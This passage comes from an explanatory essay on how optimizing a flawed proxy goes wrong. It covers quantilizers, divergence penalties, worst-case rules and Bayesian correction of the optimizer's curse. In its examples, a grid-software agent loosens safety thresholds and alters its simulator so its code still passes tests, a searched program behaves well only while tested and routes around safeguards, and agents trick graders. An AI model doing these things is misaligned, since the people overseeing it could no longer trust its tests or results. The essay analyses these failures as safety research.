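The assumption that rewards are independent is hard to accept for outcomes this detailed. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike almost every other blackout, and a proxy can capture that with very little information. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent across groups. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a whole group would be about as hard to reach as one of its members. But if the groups are as broad as "the power stays on", a capable agent could probably attain many of them. With *p* close to 1, the requirement in the example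 above falls to a few bits.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish their catastrophe from the typically much worse one an agent would cause by maximizing the negative of the true reward. In their model, the proxy contains too little information about what the designer wants, and the agent is capable enough for this to be disastrous. An optimizer may therefore have good reason to be cautious even when its errors are nothing like those an opponent would choose.

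They illustrate this with an agent that manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent could loosen the thresholds and then alter the simulator so that its code still passes, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any code change accepted.

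Limiting how hard the agent optimizes can make the same sort of proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that gains from a higher proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from the best policies available without information. They prove that for any positive amount of information about the true reward, there is some proxy and some level of optimization pressure that beats the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of those starting policies might turn out to be better than others. The result doesn't provide a method for finding the right level, and the improvement could be small.

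### Searches that find an opponent

Yudkowsky also holds that the search has no hostile aim. He compares a powerful optimizer to a genie that is looking for very high proxy scores, not for a way to ruin the wish.

One of his examples is an AI that uses smiles as a proxy for happiness. It might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, which would score highest on the proxy but be worthless. Making people truly happy would also score well, since it would produce more smiles than usual, but only a minute fraction of the number the AI could produce in other ways. An enemy could do even worse by making people miserable, but this AI has no reason to do that.

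The researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that a neutral search can find something hostile. If the options are complex enough, as computer programs or long plans can be, some of them will be adversarial strategies. A search for the program with the best test results might select one that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only while it is being tested. This can happen without anyone designing such a program on purpose, as long as it scores higher than the alternatives.

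A selected program can keep making choices after the search is over, unlike the errors in the sealed urn, which stay the same however the bettor responds. If the designers add a safeguard, the program may be able to look for a way around it, as an opponent would. The program may still have a goal other than lowering true value, in which case the harm would be a side effect.

But a rich set of options only makes it likely that such strategies exist. Whether the search selects one depends on how that strategy scores against ordinary options, which can also pass the tests. Demski and Garrabrant expect this kind of failure to appear only under stronger optimization than milder failures require, so its absence in weaker systems would not be very reassuring.

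### Turner's objection

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the opponent comes from a particular way of designing agents. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They might build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train an agent to find the plan with the highest grade. According to Turner, this agent aims for high grades rather than diamonds, so if some plan would trick the grader into giving an enormous grade, the agent is looking for that plan.

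He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One values hard work, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate most highly. They behave alike while they are young. But as the second child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans that involve spending time near the teacher get slightly better ratings. If he became intelligent enough, he would find stranger ways to raise her ratings, unrelated to school. The first child has no reason to look for ways to raise her ratings.

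Turner therefore thinks trying to build a grader that nothing can fool is a mistake. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He doesn't object to agents evaluating their plans, as a person does when they think of five things to do with their brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. That person isn't looking for whatever would most convince them that it was fun. Turner expects a sensible agent to recognize that searching every possible plan for the highest rating would mislead it, and to avoid doing so.

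One reply is that any agent that acts on the plan it rates highest is selecting for its own errors, whatever it wants. People do this too. They fall for scams, and some reason their way into bizarre ideologies while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across many more ideas like these. Turner conceded that people sometimes mislead themselves and said he now took the danger more seriously. But he noted that most of the examples involve other people trying to be persuasive, and he still expected an intelligent agent to avoid plans that exploit its own judgment.

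Others worry that an agent that holds back from searching for the best plan will lose to one that doesn't. Turner thinks the opposite is more likely, because an agent that searches everything has to spend effort protecting its judgment from its own search.

A more detailed dispute concerns an agent that can't tell diamonds from a fake that is much easier to make. Critics of Turner's view expect a good planner to discover the fake, since making it in bulk would earn a far higher score than making diamonds. Defenders reply that the agent would use its planner to find ways to get diamonds, not ways to get a high score. It would look in places where it had learned to expect diamonds, and it would have no particular reason to learn how to make the fake. The two sides agreed that an agent is optimizing for its own value function if it tries out many sequences of actions in a model of the world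 and takes the one that the function rates highest. They disagree about whether advanced AI systems will work like that.

Some present systems explicitly search for high grades. A program that keeps the highest-graded of many outputs, for example, selects for the reward model's errors regardless of the language model's own goals. Turner's objection applies better to future agents that do their own planning.

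It also doesn't cover the failure that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The optimizer in Neth's example aims to produce happiness and produces as much as the resources allow, without tricking anyone. An agent that valued *x* itself would reduce *y* to zero just as surely as one that wanted a high grade for *x*, if it optimized as hard. Turner argues that values can be imperfect without causing a disaster, whereas a grader has to withstand every plan that the agent can think of. That may be right for an agent with many values that limit one another, or one that doesn't push any of them to the extreme, but it is wrong for an agent that maximizes a single goal that leaves out something essential.

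### When the comparison holds

A search on a flawed proxy does as much harm as an opponent only if the options with the highest scores are also among the worst. Competition for resources can cause this when the proxy omits something essential, or when it counts only things that compete with the goal. If the proxy includes a substantial part of what people want that is valuable by itself, the search will usually leave more of value than an opponent would.

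The search must also be able to reach those options. It may be unable to if the missing feature has a lower bound, or if the optimizer stops early or has little control over the world. These limits can work without removing the proxy's errors.

For the errors to also behave like an opponent, something has to respond to the optimizer's precautions. A selected program with its own goals could do this, but a missing feature or a noisy estimate could not. If the errors do not change, a precaution that keeps the search away from the worst options will not cause new errors elsewhere, although a stronger search may still find existing errors that the precaution doesn't cover.

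## Worst-case rules for an optimizer with a flawed proxy

Anyone applying the worst-case rule to a flawed proxy has to decide which errors count as possible, just as a bettor at Ellsberg's urn has to decide which mixes of balls count as possible.

A worst-case rule is useless if the set of errors it guards against includes every conceivable one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, which may differ from the true reward there. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then shows the maximum reward. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. If any observed reward could correspond to any true reward, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the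 worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each possible true reward with its mirror image, in which a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1. Both can produce the same observations, so an agent behaves the same way in both cases, and a good result in one means a bad result in the other. The robot's observations don't show whether the shower is worthless and baking cakes is good, or the reverse.

To get a useful worst-case rule, the designer therefore has to assume something about the proxy's errors. They might assume that ordinary behaviour rarely does harm, or that the proxy is a fairly good guide to ordinary behaviour. These assumptions lead to different rules.

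### Quantilizers

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which relies on ordinary behaviour being mostly harmless. The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under behaviour people already trust, such as a human worker's. A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks from it at random.

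Let *b(x)* be the probability of option *x* under the base distribution. The quantilizer picks each option it keeps with probability *b(x)/q* and never picks the others. (An option that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability.) No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *h(x)* is the harm an option does, which can be zero but not negative, then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x b(x)\,h(x)$$

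where *Q(x)* is the quantilizer's probability of picking *x*. Its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. This holds whichever options are harmful and however much the proxy overrates them.

Suppose there are a million options, all equally likely under the base distribution. One of them does a million units of harm and also has the highest proxy score.

| Rule | Chance of picking the disaster | Expected harm |
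|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Maximizer | certain | 1,000,000 |

With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses among the 10,000 highest-scoring options, so it picks the disaster once in 10,000 draws on average. That may still be too often for a system in constant use. Over 10,000 independent draws, it has a 63 per cent chance of picking the disaster at least once, compared with 1 per cent for the base distribution.

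The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 10,000 of the million options were disasters and had the 10,000 highest scores, the same quantilizer would pick a disaster every time. Ordinary behaviour would cause a disaster 1 per cent of the time and 1/*q* is 100, so the bound would still hold, but at 100 per cent it would rule nothing out.

The worst-case rule recommends a quantilizer for a particular set of errors. Suppose true value is the proxy score minus some harm, and the designer knows only that the average harm under the base distribution is at most *B*. An opponent would do the most damage by putting all the harm on the option whose probability has risen by the largest factor over the base distribution. If that factor is 1/*q*, the worst expected harm is *B/q*. Among all selection rules that raise no option's probability by more than this factor, the quantilizer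 has the highest average proxy score, because it gives the top-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows.

The size of *B* then determines the best *q*. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, the top fraction *q* averages 1 − *q*/2, so the quantilizer guarantees a true value of

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{B}{q}$$

which is highest when *q* is the square root of 2*B*. If *B* is 0.02, the best *q* is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.8, while the base distribution guarantees only 0.48. If *B* is 0.00005, the best *q* is 0.01 and the guarantee is 0.99. A worst-case rule can therefore allow quite strong optimization if harm is rare enough in ordinary behaviour.

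### Why picking at random helps

Everitt and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for an agent that picks at random among all the states with an observed reward of at least δ, then stays in the one it picked. They assume that at most *k* of the *N* states are corrupt and that good states are common, with at least a share 1 − δ of all states passing the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most *k*/((1 − δ)*N*), so the agent's average true reward is at least

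$$\delta\left(1-\frac{k}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent gets an average true reward of at least 0.94.

An agent that maximizes observed reward may settle in a corrupt state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with a single belief about the true rewards can do just as badly, even if it allows for corruption. Once it has explored, it prefers one state, and that state is corrupt in some environment that fits its observations. The agent is still doing as well as it can by its own beliefs, so this worst-case result counts against maximizing expected utility only for someone who already accepts the worst case as the standard.

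Randomness can help even when the errors are already in place. Everitt and colleagues compare it to Quicksort, an algorithm that sorts most lists quickly but is very slow on lists in certain orders. Programmers can protect against those orders by shuffling the list first, though this gains nothing if the list is already in random order. Randomizing would likewise gain an agent nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. In the examples Everitt and colleagues give, though, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers. Picking at random weakens the link between the agent's choices and the corrupt states, much as Raiffa's coin does for a bettor at a rigged urn.

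The agent also has to randomize over states rather than actions. In another of their examples, one action leads to a sound state worth nearly 1, and many others all lead to the same corrupt state, which shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while an agent that picks at random between the two states will end up there only half the time.

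A quantilizer would fail here too if its base distribution gave every action the same probability, because nearly all the options it kept would lead to the corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore design a more general version that samples from policies (rules for choosing actions) according to the states that supply their reward. They say this version is unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every policy.

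### A game against an imaginary opponent

Another way to limit optimization is to make departures from ordinary behaviour costly. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, model an agent that can't evaluate every option. It starts from a default distribution *p*₀ and chooses a new distribution *p* to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

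The first term is the expected utility of choosing by *p*. The second contains the KL divergence from the default, which is the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the options that *p* picks. The solution makes *p(x)* proportional to *p*₀*(x)e*^(β*U(x)*), so better options become more likely but no option's probability falls to zero. The agent is nearly a maximizer when β is very large and stays close to the default when β is near zero.

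Ortega and Lee prove that the same distribution solves a game. After the agent commits to *p*, an imaginary opponent subtracts a cost *C(x)* from the utility of each option, and pays a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost:

$$\max_p \min_C \;\; \mathbb{E}_p[U-C] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[e^{\beta C}\right]$$

The first term is the agent's average utility after costs, and the second is the opponent's penalty, averaged over the default distribution. The opponent's best reply is to set

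$$C(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(x)}{\beta\,p_0(x)}$$

so the cost is highest where the agent has raised an option's probability the most relative to the default.

Suppose option A has utility 1 and option B has utility 0. The default is to choose each with probability 1/2, and β is 1.

| Agent's policy | Chance of A | Cost on A | Cost on B | Average utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
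| Always A | 1 | 0.69 | none that matters | 0.31 |
| Default | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Solution of the game | 0.73 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.62 |

An agent that always chooses A does worst, because the opponent can concentrate its costs there. In the solution, the opponent makes B more attractive in order to save on its own penalty, and both options end up worth 0.62 to the agent. Ortega and Lee show that this always happens. The opponent chooses costs that leave the agent indifferent among all its options, as in a Nash equilibrium. (The opponent's penalty is 1 in every row, so leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison.)

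Randomizing protects this agent because the opponent can respond to the agent's probabilities but not to the option it draws. A bettor who flips a coin gets the same protection from someone who has to fill the urn before the coin lands.

Ortega and Lee point out that other penalties correspond to other opponents, and that an agent with no penalty, which simply maximizes expected utility, corresponds to an opponent who can't change the utilities at all. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing how strong an opponent to guard against. The equivalence doesn't show which opponent is realistic, or whether the agent has anything to fear.

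Some proxy errors are also worse than those the opponent in this game produces. In the example with a million options, with β still 1, suppose every option has the same proxy score except the disaster, which scores higher. If its lead is 5 points, the soft optimizer picks it about 0.015 per cent of the time. At 10 points it does so 2 per cent of the time, and at 20 points, 99.8 per cent. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it 0.01 per cent of the time whatever the lead, because it uses scores only to rank the options.

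### When the proxy is right about ordinary behaviour

A designer who has watched a proxy work well in practice may know more about it than a quantilizer requires. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this kind of knowledge to define a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. In one example, a designer uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes, which works for typical human driving because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner.

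The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets.

To prevent this, they penalize a policy for visiting different states and actions from the reference policy. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

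$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Here μ is how often a policy visits each combination of state *s* and action *a*, with later visits counting for less. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are the same, and 1 if the new policy visits half of the reference policy's combinations twice as often and never visits the rest.

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions instead. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that visits are a better measure because they also reflect where the actions lead. A single unusual choice can put an agent in unusual states for the rest of a run. In their experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, the penalty on visits gave more true reward than the one on action probabilities.

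In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply the worst-case rule directly. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy with the highest average reward under whichever of these is worst for it.

To see what such a policy can guarantee, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Any true reward *R* in the set is then a mixture of the proxy *P* and a remainder *E*:

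$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

The remainder, *E*, also has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the new policy's average proxy reward is *m*, its average true reward is *rm* plus √(1 − *r*²) times its average *E*. The opponent can choose only *E*, and chooses it to make that average as low as possible.

Let *L* be how many times more often the new policy visits a situation than the reference policy does. The new policy's average of *E* equals the reference policy's average of *L* times *E*. Because *E* has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with *P*, subtracting 1 + *mP* from *L* doesn't change this average. What remains of *L* has a mean square of χ² − *m*². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of *E* can't be lower than −√(χ² − *m*²), and the opponent can reach that value by making *E* low wherever the new policy goes more often than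 the proxy explains. The policy's guaranteed gain over the reference policy is therefore

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Liu and colleagues reach the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Suppose *r* is 0.6. A policy with an average proxy reward of 2 and a divergence of 8 has a guarantee of 1.2 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.4, so it might do worse than the reference policy. A policy with an average proxy reward of 1 and a divergence of 1.25 has a guarantee of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5, or +0.2. The second policy is better under the worst-case rule, although its average proxy reward is half as large.

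Laidlaw and colleagues instead maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty, which on this scale is

$$m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Dividing this by *r* also gives a valid guarantee, but usually a weaker one. The table compares the two for *r* = 0.6.

| Average proxy reward | Divergence | Guarantee from the worst-case rule | Guarantee from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
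| 1 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The two methods disagree about the last two policies. A policy with an average proxy reward of *m* must have a divergence of at least *m*², and the worst-case rule counts only the divergence beyond that minimum against it. The policy with a divergence of 4 is exactly at the minimum, so it departs from the reference policy only as much as its proxy reward requires and gives the opponent nothing to exploit. The penalty counts all of the divergence, so it favours the policy with more proxy reward.

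The formula also applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice, because its divergence is 1/*q* − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed and *r* is 0.9, a *q* of 0.2 guarantees a gain of at least 0.64, but a *q* of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1.78. How much optimization is safe depends on what the designer assumes is possible, since 0.01 was the best value of *q* when the designer instead assumed that average harm was at most 0.00005.

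### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their rule in five simulated environments, each with a proxy for training and a separate true reward for evaluation:

- **Traffic:** self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commute time.
- **Pandemic:** an agent sets the level of lockdown. The proxy omits political costs.
- **Glucose:** an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy measures the expected cost to the patient, and the true reward measures health risk.
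- **Tomato:** an agent waters tomato plants on a grid. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **Language model:** a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the truth.

They compared their method with ORPO, from Laidlaw and colleagues. The figures below are scaled so that the reference policy scores 0. The worst-case columns use the least favourable true reward with the assumed correlation, and leave out situations the reference policy never visits.

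| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case rule | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst-case rule had the better worst case in all five environments, by a huge margin in two. ORPO earned more of the actual true reward in three, as one would expect when the other rule gives up some reward to guard against the worst case. When Liu and colleagues sampled many possible true rewards for the traffic and pandemic environments, their policies also earned higher rewards on average, with less variation, over a wide range of correlations.

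Some of the advantage came from better measurement. Both methods train a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation, and Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO trained this network too little. Training it more improved ORPO's worst case in all four environments where they tried it. In the tomato environment, ORPO's worst case reached −1.1, better than the worst-case rule's −1.4. The worst-case policy visited unfamiliar situations less often, but this makes it safer only if the reward in those situations could be below about −13,500.

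The negative numbers in the last column are a more serious problem. An agent that copies the reference policy has an average proxy reward of 0 and a divergence of 0, so its guarantee is 0. A policy that solved the worst-case problem would therefore score at least 0. Training must have missed the best policy in every environment, and the agents would have had a better guarantee if they had kept the reference policy.

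A smaller set of possible rewards gave better guarantees. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The worst case over these rewards was +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. When they let the opponent use features of the true reward that the proxy had left out, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee was positive only if the designer had listed the right features.

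### Choosing the correlation

The rule also needs a value for *r*, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to choose one. They tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose among them mostly by worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

The choice of *r* made a large difference. In the tomato environment, the reference policy earned a true reward of 6.0 before rescaling. Training with *r* = 0.4 raised this to 8.2, but *r* = 0.7 reduced it to 0.2. In the traffic environment, only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy. Across the nine values and four environments that Liu and colleagues report, the worst-case rule beat the reference policy's true reward in only 13 of 36 cases. ORPO did so in 15, using penalties calculated from the same values of *r*, although these penalties covered a narrower range than its developers would normally search.

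If the designer can measure the true reward in a sample of situations, they can estimate *r* from the sample and use the low end of the confidence interval. Liu and colleagues suggest this, along with training a policy to limit its regret over all values of *r*, but they test neither.

### Unfamiliar situations and rare errors

None of these guarantees covers a policy that enters situations the reference policy never visits. The correlation puts no limit on the reward there, so in the worst case it could be arbitrarily low, and the divergence is infinite. This should in principle keep the agent away, but the agent relies on an estimate of the divergence, and Liu and colleagues found that some ORPO policies still entered such situations. They detected no such cases in the pandemic and glucose environments, but they caution that the network may have missed rare events.

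A quantilizer avoids the problem by picking only options that have nonzero probability under the base distribution. It therefore can't discover anything that the people or systems behind that distribution would never have tried.

Large but rare errors cause problems even in familiar situations. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail when proxy scores are heavy-tailed. A chi-squared penalty is less prone to this failure. Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³ under the reference policy. A new policy that scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise matches the reference policy, raises the average score by about 15 points. Its KL divergence is 0.15, less than the divergence from picking the better of two outputs. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, so a chi-squared penalty would easily outweigh the gain.

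With a heavier tail, the chi-squared penalty fails too. If the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*^1.5, a policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 times can raise its average score by about 30 points with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1. The scores then have infinite variance, so their correlation with the true reward isn't defined and neither guarantee applies.

Errors can also be too rare to show up when the designer estimates *r*. For the earlier proxy that overrates one option in 1,000 by 1,000 points, the true *r* is only about 0.03, low enough to warrant extreme caution. But a designer who checks 100 options at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors. They would then estimate *r* as 1, and both methods would set the penalty to zero.

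## The expected-utility reply: model the selection instead

An optimizer may not need a worst-case rule if it can account for its search favouring overrated options. It could lower each score by its expected error, then pick the option with the highest corrected score, which is ordinary expected-utility maximization. This objection is strong because those who make it accept that hard search on a flawed proxy selects harmful errors, and deny only that the optimizer therefore needs a different decision rule.

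### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy for the optimizer's curse themselves. The agent needs a prior, meaning a distribution for how good options usually are, and an estimate of how noisy each score is. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and a score *x* has a normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the option's expected true value is

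$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

A very noisy score therefore shrinks most of the way back to the mean, while a precise one hardly moves.

In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, the five good ones had precise scores and the five bad ones had very noisy scores. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the correction reverses the order of the two best-looking actions:

| Action | Score | Noise | Share of the score kept | Corrected score |
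|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking bad action | 96 | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Best-looking good action | 12 | 2 | 96% | 11.5 |

If the agent corrects all ten scores, it picks a good action almost every time, and the average true value of its choice rises from about −17 to 10. It only needs to know which scores are noisy, not which actions are bad.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) prove in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that, if the prior is right, the agent doesn't also need to correct for having picked the best of many scores. The corrected score is already the average true value of all options with that score and that noise, and picking an option for its score doesn't change this average. But a team that tests the same change many times and looks only at the tests that went well does have to model the selection.

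Mudd and colleagues at Meta tried the correction on 167 product experiments that the company had repeated. Simple shrinkage reduced the average error by 12 per cent compared with taking the results at face value. A version that adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment reduced it by 21 per cent.

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the remedy, asked where the prior should come from. Sometimes it can be estimated from the scores themselves. One reader imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each with a number written on it. The number on the first box is 50, which is exactly how many coins it holds. For each of the other nine, somebody rolled two 20-sided dice, added the difference between them to the true number of coins, and wrote down the result. The numbers on those boxes are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

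The nine numbers average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so the boxes probably hold similar amounts. An agent that estimates its prior from these figures keeps only 7 per cent of each number's distance from the average. It corrects the 60 to 49.4 and takes the first box instead. This is the right choice, because the other nine hold 45 coins each.

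### An agent that knows only Goodhart's law

In *All I know is Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that has no estimate of the noise and knows nothing about its proxy except that Goodhart's law applies to it.

He starts with an agent that knows even less. It accepts that the proxy may be wrong but thinks every pattern of errors is as likely as its mirror image, in which each overrated option is underrated by the same amount. The errors then average zero for every option, so an expected-utility maximizer ignores them and maximizes the proxy.

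Armstrong argues that Goodhart's law breaks this symmetry. Suppose a factory's goal is to make nails, but its output is measured by counting straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximizes the count will make a huge amount of useless metal. In the mirror image, the true goal is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, so maximizing the count achieves nearly all of it. People who worry about Goodhart's law don't have goals like that in mind. Armstrong therefore also tells the agent that maximizing the proxy would produce less true value than some default policy.

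For example, suppose the default policy has a proxy score and a true value of 0. The policy that maximizes the proxy scores 10, and its error (the score minus the true value) is equally likely to be −20, −5, 5 or 20. Its expected true value is 10, so the agent adopts it. Once the agent learns that this policy is worse than the default, it knows that the error is more than 10, so it must be 20. The policy is therefore worth −10, and the agent maximizes expected utility by rejecting it.

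One reader objected that the extra fact rules out very little. If another policy scores 9 and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, its expected true value is still 9. The agent will adopt that policy instead, and the result could be just as bad. The fact is useful only to an agent that knows how the errors on different policies are related.

Another reader considered a proxy that leaves out one feature, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where true value first rises and then falls. Even an agent that knew it was missing exactly one feature couldn't tell when to stop without knowing how much that feature mattered and how many resources were left. Armstrong himself wrote that the agent would need more information than his one fact to find the right goal.

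### The Game of Drawers

Soares, who invented Paranoid Perry, goes further and argues that maxmin isn't even a good way to be cautious. In *Knightian uncertainty*, titled after another name for ambiguity, he objects that the rule guards against one class of uncertainty and gambles on the rest. His example has two boxes with two drawers each:

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average gain $3) | Win $2 |
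| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average gain $5) | Win $10 |

The bettor must choose a drawer without knowing which box it belongs to. They trust the odds inside each drawer but have no probability for either box. If utility is measured in dollars, the lowest expected value is 3 for drawer A and 2 for drawer B. A maxmin bettor therefore chooses A, which loses 1,000 dollars 99 per cent of the time, over B, which never loses money. An expected-utility maximizer who thought the boxes equally likely would value A at 4 dollars and B at 6, and would choose B unless they were more than five-sixths sure of facing Box 1.

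The example is fragile, because A beats B by only a dollar in Box 1. If losing 1,000 dollars feels as bad as losing 1,002, the maxmin bettor chooses B. They also choose B if they aren't quite sure of the odds. For example, if the chance of the big prize could be as low as 0.9 per cent, A's worst expected value is a loss of about 97 dollars.

But both repairs help Soares's case. One puts caution in the utilities, where he thinks it belongs, and an expected-utility maximizer can do the same. Soares would refuse to pay a million dollars for a ticket that returns 2,000,001 dollars if a coin landed heads, and he would refuse the same bet on tails, but he would accept both together for a certain profit of one dollar. A maxmin bettor can make the same choices, but Soares can explain them without appealing to ambiguity about the odds, because losing a million dollars would ruin him. The other repair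 moves the odds in the drawers into the set of distributions *C*. The rule doesn't specify which uncertainties belong there, and its advice changes completely depending on which ones are included.

Soares also objects that the rule can make a person ignore excellent opportunities. Perry turned down 2-to-1 odds on whichever tennis player he picked. A maxmin bettor would turn down even billion-to-one odds if *C* contained both 0 and 1 as the chance that a given player had won.

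Soares does not object to caution around real opponents, but a Bayesian can be less cautious when the evidence suggests there is no opponent. An optimizer could treat its own search the same way, discounting high scores as much as its experience with the proxy warrants.

### Searching for mistakes in the correction

Yudkowsky replies that the correction for errors in the proxy depends on the prior and the noise estimates, and that a wide search will select the options for which these are wrong. Suppose the agent has recorded the noise on the bad action as 2 when it is really 100. The correction then shrinks the bad action's score only from 96 to 92, which easily beats the good action's 11.5.

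Even rare mistakes of this kind can decide the outcome. Suppose there are always five good actions with precise scores and a varying number of bad actions with noisy scores. Each noisy score has a 1 per cent chance of being recorded as precise.

| Bad actions searched | Chance that a bad one wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 31% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 98% | −19.3 |

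The correction works almost perfectly in the small search. In the large one, noise is recorded incorrectly for about ten bad actions, and each of these has a 37 per cent chance of outscoring all the good actions.

A defender of expected utility can answer that the agent should doubt its own records, which makes absurdly high scores easy to catch. A score of 96 is about 10¹⁸ times more likely with noise of 100 than with noise of 2. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-million chance that the noise is 100 and not the recorded 2, it will conclude that the record is wrong and correct the score to about 1.

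Moderately high scores are harder to correct. An agent that gives each record a 1 per cent chance of being wrong lowers a score of 30 only to about 27. A bad action whose noise is recorded wrongly now has a 10 per cent chance of beating the good ones, down from 37 per cent. This is a large improvement, but a search over enough actions will still find a bad one that beats them.

The agent also has to consider the right kind of mistake. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose designers define human values as whatever a certain procedure would read from human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what the procedure would find, so it listens when people object. Later it scans a brain, becomes certain that the procedure's answer is to give people heroin, and no longer has a reason to listen. If the procedure was flawed, the AI has lost its doubts without getting any closer to what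 people want.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* makes a related argument about choosing between charities, saying that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. Meta could check its corrections against 167 repeated experiments, but an agent comparing untried plans has no such results to check against.

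### Whether a worst-case set fails in the same way

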